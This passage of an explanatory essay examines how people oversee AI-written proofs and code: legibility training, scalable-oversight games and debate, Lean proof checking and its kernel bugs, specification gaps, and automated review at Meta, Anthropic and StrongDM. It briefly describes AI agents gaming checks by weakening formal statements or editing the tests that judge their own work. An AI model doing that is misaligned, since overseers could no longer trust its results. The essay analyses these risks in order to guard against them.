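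But the helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. A project might still benefit from using the clearer model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque model gets 90 of 100 tasks right, but reviewers correctly judge only 60% of both its right and wrong solutions. They accept 54 right solutions and 4 wrong ones. A clearer model gets only 80 right, but reviewers correctly judge 90% of both kinds, so they accept 72 right solutions and 2 wrong ones. The less accurate model gives the project more usable work and fewer hidden faults. If software can check the result completely, as it can with some mathematical proofs, the project has less reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

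Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid some of the loss by working out the answer by any method and then writing a separate argument that the answer is correct. This would only partly help with code, since the team still has to maintain the code itself.

This method fits the purposes of a comprehension gate better than the others described here. A project could ask contributors to use agents trained this way, or could reject code that a small model can't check reliably. The author and reviewer would still have to read and understand the change, but they would do so faster and with fewer mistakes. A person could still understand only a limited number of changes in a day. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and so far the evidence that it helps human readers comes from short maths problems.

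### When the AI is far more capable than its judge

Kirchner and colleagues' method worked when the checker model had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the large model. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solutions that people found hard to follow. The method also failed when the two models were equally large, possibly because the large one could predict the checker's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

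Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this gap more generally by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. The four games included a debate and one about code with a deliberately hidden flaw. Each player had a rating of the kind that chess players have, called an Elo rating. If one player is rated g points below the other, its chance of winning is

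1/(1 + 10^(g/400))

The weaker player has a 24% chance at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points. These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the games' results.

Engels and colleagues found that general ability improves a player's rating in a game only within a certain range. Players below that range can't do the task at all, and extra ability above it makes no difference. An overseer may therefore cope with a much more capable system on an easy task but fail on a harder one. According to the summary of these results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success in all four fell as the system became stronger.

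People's abilities stay roughly the same while models improve, so this gap will keep growing for human reviewers. Engels and colleagues also analysed a way to divide the gap into smaller steps, in which people oversee a slightly stronger model, that model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, and so on. Every step has to work. If each of five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 59% of the time.

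A chain like this depends on weaker AI models judging stronger ones well, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help them do so. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could have been due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

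A software team can measure the gap for its own reviewers, much as McAleese and colleagues did. It could insert known bugs into 50 old changes, mix them with 50 sound ones, and have reviewers judge some unaided and others with a critic or a debate. If the critic or debate helps reviewers catch more bugs without rejecting more sound changes, the team has a reason to use it. The team would need to repeat the test whenever it adopts a stronger agent, using subtle bugs written by that agent. Bugs that people insert may be easier to recognise than the agent's own.

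## Can a machine-checked proof stand in for understanding?

Critics and debates still leave a person to judge the AI's work. Formal verification gives most of that job to a checking program. The program checks a logical proof that a theorem or piece of software meets its specification, a precise statement of what it is supposed to establish. It applies the same fixed rules to every step, so it can check proofs that are too long or difficult for any person to follow. People still have to decide whether the specification matches what they meant.

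### How a proof checker works

The proof checker most popular among mathematicians is Lean, in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines "even": a number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. The statement is that if m and n are even, so is m + n. A proof could go like this:

1. Since m is even, there is a number a such that m = a + a.
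2. Since n is even, there is a number b such that n = b + b.
3. So m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), and k = a + b meets the definition.

Lean breaks a proof like this into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step against the rules of logic and the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If the author had chosen k = a + b + 1, the equation would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. Once a proof passes, people can rely on the theorem's statement "without any need to read the proof itself", according to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026).

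People still need to read the definitions and the statement. If the author had carelessly defined an even number as one for which there is a k with n = k, every number would be even. The kernel would still accept the theorem, but it would no longer be about even numbers.

Even experts can misstate a theorem in Lean. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version makes the same claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

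That mistake would at least stop anyone from proving the theorem, but other mistakes make a proof easier. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a formal theorem can pass every check even though it proves less than its author intended or assumes something impossible. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because no even prime is greater than 2.

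Authors can also leave gaps on purpose. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that if they write "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean lets them continue as if they had proved the statement. This is useful for unfinished work, and the gaps are easy to detect because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes without proof. For the main results in *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), the command listed only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

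Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that few people could write them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is about five times as long as mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and nobody is likely to read all of it.

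### Can people trust the checker?

Anyone who doesn't read the proof depends on the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

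The usual precaution is to run a second checker written by other programmers. Kumar's disproof also passed one such checker, nanoda, because the copy used was a week old and still had an unrelated bug that had just been fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura is more positive about second checkers, since the false proof needed two different bugs to pass and would have failed on an up-to-date copy of nanoda.

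Since then, developers have applied formal verification to the checker itself. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to make another version of con-leche in a different programming language.

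Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Weakening the statement would probably be an easier way for an agent to succeed than exploiting a bug, and no kernel can detect it.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

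On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

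The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project.

The three withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and since 55% of the papers had no code, a single error was more likely than not to fall among them by chance. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that a kernel catches slips like a wrong sign, because the next step no longer follows.

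A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Of the 290 theorems with code, the Xena Project found about 38 (13%) where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

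The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about AI-generated Lean code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists:

- Does the formal statement match the written one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second checker agree?

A computer can answer the last three questions, though it may need to be a large one. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By mid-November, people had not gone through all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, but Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

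An expert can usually match the statements quickly, but it can take a lot of reading when a theorem uses concepts that mathlib doesn't yet define. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions a reader would have to check. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for inspecting operating system code, 5,600 lines would take about 37 hours and 250,000 would take almost 1,700. Advanced mathematics is probably slower to read than operating system code, and few people are qualified to check it.

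Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that its system had proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning works well for a complete classification, where most mistakes would make the theorem false, but it doesn't catch mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove.

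### What the Yang–Mills committee added

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced a machine-checked proof and brought it to five physicists led by David Gross. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version is 1,147 pages long.

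Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can confirm that each step follows from the one before, so the committee did not need to. The hard question, they write, is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee compared the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written version.

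The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Proving that a theory with certain properties exists is not enough if a different theory could have the same properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

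A better kernel could not have done any of this, because the committee had to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. That took human understanding of the subject, though not of every step in the proof. Five experts also needed several weeks to deal with one submission, and some mathematicians objected to the committee keeping the proof private in the meantime. On 25 November the committee released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed, and said it would recruit more experts to help with reviews. Even when a machine checks the proofs, a shortage of qualified people can create a queue.

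### When the written proof is different

Mathematicians usually learn from the written version of a proof, and machine-checking the formal version may reveal little about the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written proof. The proof shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time.

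An AI translating a paper into Lean could easily reach a step that doesn't work, find another way to prove the same conclusion, and leave the paper unchanged. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But someone who studies the paper to learn the method may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so none can always translate it faithfully. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't stop an expert from comparing one paper with its Lean version, but it means a project can't expect software to do that comparison reliably in every case.

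### What mathematical libraries ask people to explain

Mathlib has more than 700 contributors, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. Lean checks every proof, but human experts also review what goes in. Mathlib's documentation rules require each file to begin with an overview, and each definition and major theorem to have a description in ordinary language.

Contributors have to explain their definitions because other people will build on them. Lean can't check whether a definition is the most useful one, or whether it will surprise the next person who uses it. In mathlib, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This is convenient and causes no contradiction, but a reader who doesn't know about it could misunderstand a theorem that contains a fraction.

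AI can now produce formal mathematics much faster than people can review it to this standard. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think formalising badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Proofs also have to be short enough to maintain. An AI-generated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was about 500,000 lines long, according to Hales, before pruning reduced it to about 200,000.

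Smaller projects have found ways to focus people's attention on the statements. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), the authors chose the definitions and what to prove, and AI agents wrote all the Lean code. Several AI models then reviewed each main claim, and the authors or their agents narrowed any that a reviewer found overstated. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) has agents report several things for each theorem, including the original statement, the Lean version, a translation of that version back into ordinary language, and an honest status, such as "statement needs review".

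Translating the Lean statement back into plain language lets someone who can't read Lean compare it with the original statement. This takes only a minute or two for a short theorem. But the agent could also mistranslate its own code, so an expert should still read the Lean version of anything important.

### The specification gap in software

Programmers can use the same method to prove that code does what its specification says. The specification gap is the difference between what it says and what people want. Suppose a team asks an agent for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the only requirement is that the program returns a sorted list. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The table shows what happens to the list 3, 1, 3 as the team adds requirements:

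| Requirement added | A result that still meets the specification | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in order | An empty list | All the numbers have gone |
| It contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 | One of the 3s has gone |
| It has the same length as the input | 1, 1, 3 | A 3 has turned into a 1 |
| It contains each value the same number of times | 1, 3, 3 | Nothing |

"Containing the same items" has at least two meanings here, although it sounds clear enough in conversation. Only the meaning in the last row is strict enough.

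The final specification still doesn't require the program to be fast. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orders, so trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. If the list contained customers sorted by surname, the team might also want people with the same surname to stay in their original order. Each of these requirements is easy to write down once someone has thought of it.

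The same applies to the shop that offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more after vouchers. The agent can't prove that its faulty line is correct if the specification mentions vouchers, but it can if it writes the specification itself and leaves them out. People therefore need to write the specification, or at least check it carefully, before they rely on a proof.

### AI-written programs with proofs

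Proving code correct used to take far longer than writing it. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code. The proof had over 20 lines for every line of code. At that rate, a feature that took a week to build would take another ten weeks to prove, which few companies would pay for.

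Machine-checked proofs take much less work to write with AI, which has improved quickly at the task. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications, most of them for small tasks, and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% of those in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that, early in 2026, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean and proved that the new code was correct for every possible input. The new code also passed the library's existing tests.

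Those tests still matter after the proof. The most obvious specification for a compression program is that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification but saves no space.

Verified code can also be fast. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel. But building it took months of an expert's attention. Breitner explained his first idea to Claude at the end of July 2026, worked on it for a few weeks and abandoned it because it was too slow. Lean's developers announced the finished checker in mid-October. The work was far quicker than a project like seL4, though few programmers know enough logic to supervise such work.

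A larger test has begun with Signal, a messaging service with more than 100 million users. In April 2026, Signal's developers, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced a plan to verify the rules Signal uses to protect messages and the code that implements them. De Moura describes the plan in another talk called *Lean* (2026).

Compression, proof checking and secure messaging suit formal verification because people can state exactly what the software must do, and a hidden fault could harm many users. A specification for a pleasant website or a helpful error message is much harder to write. Even when a program has exact rules, a proof covers only what people modelled. A payment system may follow its specification and still fail because a bank's server sends data in an unexpected format.

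### Is a correct result enough?

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". On this view, a machine-checked proof can serve its purpose even if nobody understands it. Engineers who use a theorem to design a bridge need it to be true but seldom read its proof. Mathematicians also rely on results they have not checked, because no researcher can personally verify everything, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. A machine-checked proof may deserve more trust than a long paper that two referees have read.

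Other mathematicians want more from a proof than verification. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) contrasts formalisation that pays close attention to every argument, and that people and machines can both read, with code that only verifies the final statement. It favours the first approach as better for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects to the release more broadly, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and that OpenAI ignored the norms of research.

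The disagreement depends partly on what people want to do next. Someone who only wants to use a theorem loses little if nobody understands its proof, but solving a related problem requires the ideas, because a proof often contains a method that works elsewhere. Little was lost for Fermat's Last Theorem because Anthropic's AI followed a 1995 written account that mathematicians already understood, as Buzzard describes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). A new proof that exists only as millions of lines of code would tell mathematicians that the theorem is true, but very little else until someone worked out the ideas behind it.

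A machine-checked proof lets mathematicians use a theorem now and study its proof later, perhaps with an AI to explain it. Without one, they have to understand the argument before they can safely rely on it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI and Lean to verify his own papers and improve his research, so the same person can both have a checked proof and understand it. But people who can put off studying a proof may never get round to it, especially when new theorems arrive every week.

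Software teams face a similar choice, but they also have to keep changing their code. When the shop changes its delivery rule, someone has to write a new specification, and an agent has to produce new code and a new proof. The team could manage this while understanding only the specification, as long as it covers everything customers depend on. If it doesn't, someone will eventually have to read the code.

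A proof could therefore satisfy LLVM's maintainers in some cases, since their main test is whether a contribution is worth the time it takes to review, and they already welcome proofs from Alive2. It would not satisfy Ghostty's rule, even if the code were more reliable than any code a contributor could explain. It also would not teach a newcomer much about the codebase, unless the newcomer had to write the specification.

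## What do organisations that no longer read every line do instead?

Most software has no proof of correctness, so a company that wants to merge changes nobody has read needs other protection. Companies usually start with risk tiering, setting the amount of human checking by the estimated harm a change could do. A corrected spelling mistake might need no reviewer, and a change to the billing system might need two. Companies then add automated checks, AI reviewers and ways to undo a change quickly. Meta approves many low-risk changes this way, and Anthropic does something similar for the code of its own coding agent. StrongDM, which sells security software, forbids people to review code.

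### How Meta approves changes automatically

Meta's system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). According to Adams and colleagues, what a change has to pass depends on where it came from:

| Source of the change | What RADAR requires |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule that makes the same kind of edit everywhere, such as updating an old function call | Advance approval of the rule, but no AI review of each change |
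| A bulk edit that an AI model writes afresh for each piece of code | A low risk score and an AI review of every change |
| A runbook, which is a stored prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code | The same, plus a clean record over the past 60 days and a daily limit |
| A person | The same score and review, usually with a stricter limit on risk, plus a suitable job and a team that responds to failures |

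Fixed rules come closest to satisfying a comprehension gate. Someone can study a rule once and then rely on it in 10,000 places, because it works the same way in all of them. An AI model might do something unexpected in any one of them, so RADAR checks each change the model makes.

A machine-learning model sets the risk score by estimating how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live system. Changes from runbooks with good records can skip human review if they are among the safest 50%. Changes from most other AI sources must be among the safest 20%, and changes from human authors among the safest 5%. People probably face the strictest limit because their work is more varied than a runbook's. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has effectively dropped the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

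That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and classifies each part of the change as safe, such as added tests or deleted dead code, or risky, such as a possible security hole. It approves a change only if every part is safe and its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. A score of 8 doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time, unless Meta has compared its scores with what happened later.

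RADAR also applies fixed checks that involve no AI judgement. For example, it excludes open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law, and it checks the results of automated tests. Approved changes from automated sources wait a set time before they merge, so a person can still reject them.

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, because a short clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. A runbook that causes an incident once in every 100 changes has about a 5% chance of making 300 changes without one. The daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, limits the damage if such a runbook qualifies. It would cause an average of one incident every ten days at the lowest limit and 20 a day at the highest.

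### Why RADAR's changes fail less often

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues published their results in May 2026. People reverted its changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and its changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to fail, so these figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

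An example in the paper, a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes will cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged changes contain 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 contain 40, a rate of about 0.4%. The unflagged changes would therefore cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones even if nobody reviewed anything. RADAR usually accepts a narrower group than these unflagged changes and also excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain much or perhaps all of the difference.

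Adams and colleagues also calculate the rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not merge. A change that never merges can't cause an incident or need reverting. If none of those changes merged, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be a little over half that of other changes, instead of a third. Some probably merged after a person looked at them, which would make the correction smaller.

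A footnote gives more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident, and the footnote seems to mean that they did not think a human reviewer would have caught any of them. Meta could test this by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes. The paper does not present its comparison as a causal estimate.

The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but no duration can fall by more than 100%. If human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction was about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70%. The paper doesn't specify the calculation. The 35% reduction it reports in time spent in review is possible, but simpler changes would probably have got through faster anyway.

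Risk tiering may improve the human review that remains, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In the example above, one in every 100 changes is harmful overall, compared with six in every 100 flagged changes. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that reviewers catch 40% of the harmful changes they see when they read everything and 70% when they read only the flagged changes. They would catch 40 harmful changes by reading all 10,000 and 42 by reading only the 1,000 flagged. The company would get about the same protection for a tenth of the reading, and the AI reviewer might catch more harmful changes among the rest.

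That benefit depends on how accurately the score reflects risk. A model trained on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure, and its training data leaves out damage that nobody recorded as an incident.

### Layers of checks for Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. In October 2026 Wang explained that the team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. A typical change goes through these steps:

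1. Claude runs the tests before opening a pull request, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first one's conversation.
2. Automated tests run on the pull request, and any failure blocks it.
3. Several AI agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate AI review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and sets the number of people who must approve the change at none, one or two.
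5. The tests run again with the change added to the latest version of the code.
6. The team releases the change behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn new code off without another release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users who have chosen the newest version, then everyone else.
7. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can fix a fault, turn off the flag or revert the change.

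Some changes always need a person. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on Anthropic's process, lists changes to billing, to the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers, and to the files that control the automated tests. If the updater breaks, Anthropic may not be able to send users the repair, and an agent that could change the tests without a person's approval could weaken the checks on its own work.

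Anthropic moved to this arrangement within months. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which accompanied the launch of its AI reviewer in March 2026, said the reviewer would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". The reviewer had raised the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. By October, some changes no longer needed a person's approval.

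The team had to limit the AI reviewers as well. paddo notes that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and tells the author to rethink the change. The team also tests the reviewer on past incidents and adopts a new prompt or model only if the score improves.

People can lose track of the code even when they stay involved. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the team often fixes the problem a reviewer found before the author comes back. This saves the author an interruption, but an author who doesn't look at the fix may never learn what was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the codebase in their head. That was already true of most large programs before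 AI. It would be more worrying if there were parts of the program that nobody understood.

### Why fewer changes were reverted

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that people reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because the share would normally rise if the team were simply letting more faults through. But the total number of reverts may still have grown. For example, if the team had reverted 5% of 1,000 changes before and 3% of 2,000 afterwards, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

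There are also several ways for the share to fall without the review process getting better:

- Newer Claude models may have written better code.
- The team may have turned off faulty features with flags, or repaired them with another change, instead of reverting them.
- People had less time to discover faults in September's changes than in June's.
- The mix of changes may have become safer.

The last of these can have a large effect. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) describes Twill, a company with two engineers whose agents write most of the code. Over six months, its merged pull requests grew 24-fold. The share that were new features fell from 66% to 16%, while the share that were guardrails, such as tests and other automated checks, rose from 12% to 36%. If a company with these proportions reverted 5% of its new features and 1% of everything else throughout, its overall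 revert rate would fall from 3.6% to 1.6%. That is a bigger drop than Anthropic's, even though no kind of change would have become more reliable. Nothing suggests that the mix at Anthropic shifted this much, but a company would need to report reverts separately for each kind of change to rule out this effect.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In November it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). The figures cover only a few months at a company with unusually good access to AI, and there is no similar team that kept human review to compare them with. They show that a team can more than double its output without an obvious rise in reverts, but not how much any one layer contributed to that.

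### StrongDM's rule against human review

McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (February 2026) sets out two rules that StrongDM's AI team follows, "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what limits it must respect. Agents then write the code, run it and revise it until it behaves as required. Willison (2026) connects this to what the writer Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory", where nobody even looks at the agents' code.

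The agents test their work against a "Digital Twin Universe", which StrongDM describes as copies of outside services such as the messaging service Slack and the login service Okta. The copies let agents test failures that would be hard to arrange in the real service, but they help only where they are accurate. For example, agents might mistakenly write code that relies on a service never sending the same message twice, and build the same mistake into the copy. The code would pass every test, then go wrong the first time the real service repeated a message.

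StrongDM's method still requires people to understand the intended behaviour, though not the code, so the weaknesses of specifications apply here too.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the method makes it hard to trace a failure to a responsible person. Nobody reviewed the code, wrote the test it passed or built the copy it ran against, but existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. StrongDM could still accept responsibility for its product as a company. After a failure, though, its engineers would have to start learning how the code works when they most needed to know it, probably with an agent's help.

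Computing replaces some of the work reviewers would have done, and it isn't cheap. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer has room to improve. Over 250 working days, that comes to $250,000 per engineer. Twill consistently spends more on running automated tests than on AI, according to *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026).

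Twill has also published figures on urgent fixes to its live product. It merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November. Urgent fixes peaked at eight in August, seven of them for defects. There were four in November, one for a defect and three for urgent business changes. This is a good record for two people, though it covers one small product and can't include faults nobody has noticed. Cate thinks this kind of checking is much harder to add to an existing codebase than to build in from the start, especially for medium-sized teams. There is less public evidence about how well StrongDM's software has performed.

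### Do AI reviewers miss what AI authors miss?

These arrangements depend on AI reviewers catching AI authors' mistakes. Companies can run as many reviewers as they can pay for, but extra reviewers help much less if they all miss the same mistakes. As paddo points out, the author, the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude.

Imagine 100 faults, 10 of which a certain model can't recognise however often it looks. It also misses one in ten of the others by chance on each attempt. A different model has 10 blind spots of its own, and the two models have five in common. The table shows how many faults would get through:

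| Reviews | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One review | 19 |
| Two reviews by the same model | 10.9 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 10.0 |
| One review by each model | 6.9 |

The second review by the same model catches most of the faults that the first missed by chance. Three more reviews catch almost nothing, because the model can't detect the faults that remain. If all its misses were due to chance, five reviews would leave almost no faults. Claude Code's second agent reviews changes in a fresh conversation, so the author's reasoning doesn't influence it, but it has the same training as the author.

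Some evidence suggests that models have stable blind spots. When paddo had models repeat real coding tasks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, no company's model succeeded.

In paddo's own work, models from other companies review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Of the 51 second reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026, 29 found at least one serious bug. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a delay in the payment system. Claude checked the second models' findings against the code and judged about a quarter of them false.

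These numbers are rough. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Developers had edited some of the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. Claude did not review the code a second time for comparison, so part of the gain may have come from looking again rather than from using a different model.

### A test with planted defects

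In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) measured how well an AI reviewer caught known defects. The pipeline uses AI agents to analyse X-ray observations and write new analysis tools when they need them. Each tool has to pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different company. A person later decides whether to add it to the trusted collection.

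Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the tools. Some made the code invent data, and others gave wrong results, for example by confusing degrees with radians. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The reviewer was especially valuable where a tool's own tests were poor, catching all 15 defects that produced wrong results without failing any test.

The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Most of its objections to these changes were about real weaknesses, often in the tests, so they were not all false alarms. But it sometimes gave a different verdict when it reviewed the same change again.

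Zhou tested eight models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

Strict reviewers like these create a lot of work when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewer performs as it did in Zhou's test. It would reject nearly all 20, along with about 570 of the 980 sound ones. A person who spent ten minutes on each rejected change would need about 98 hours, compared with 167 hours to read all 1,000 at the same pace. In Zhou's system, the coding agent handles most rejections by revising the tool and resubmitting it, which uses computing time instead of a person's time.

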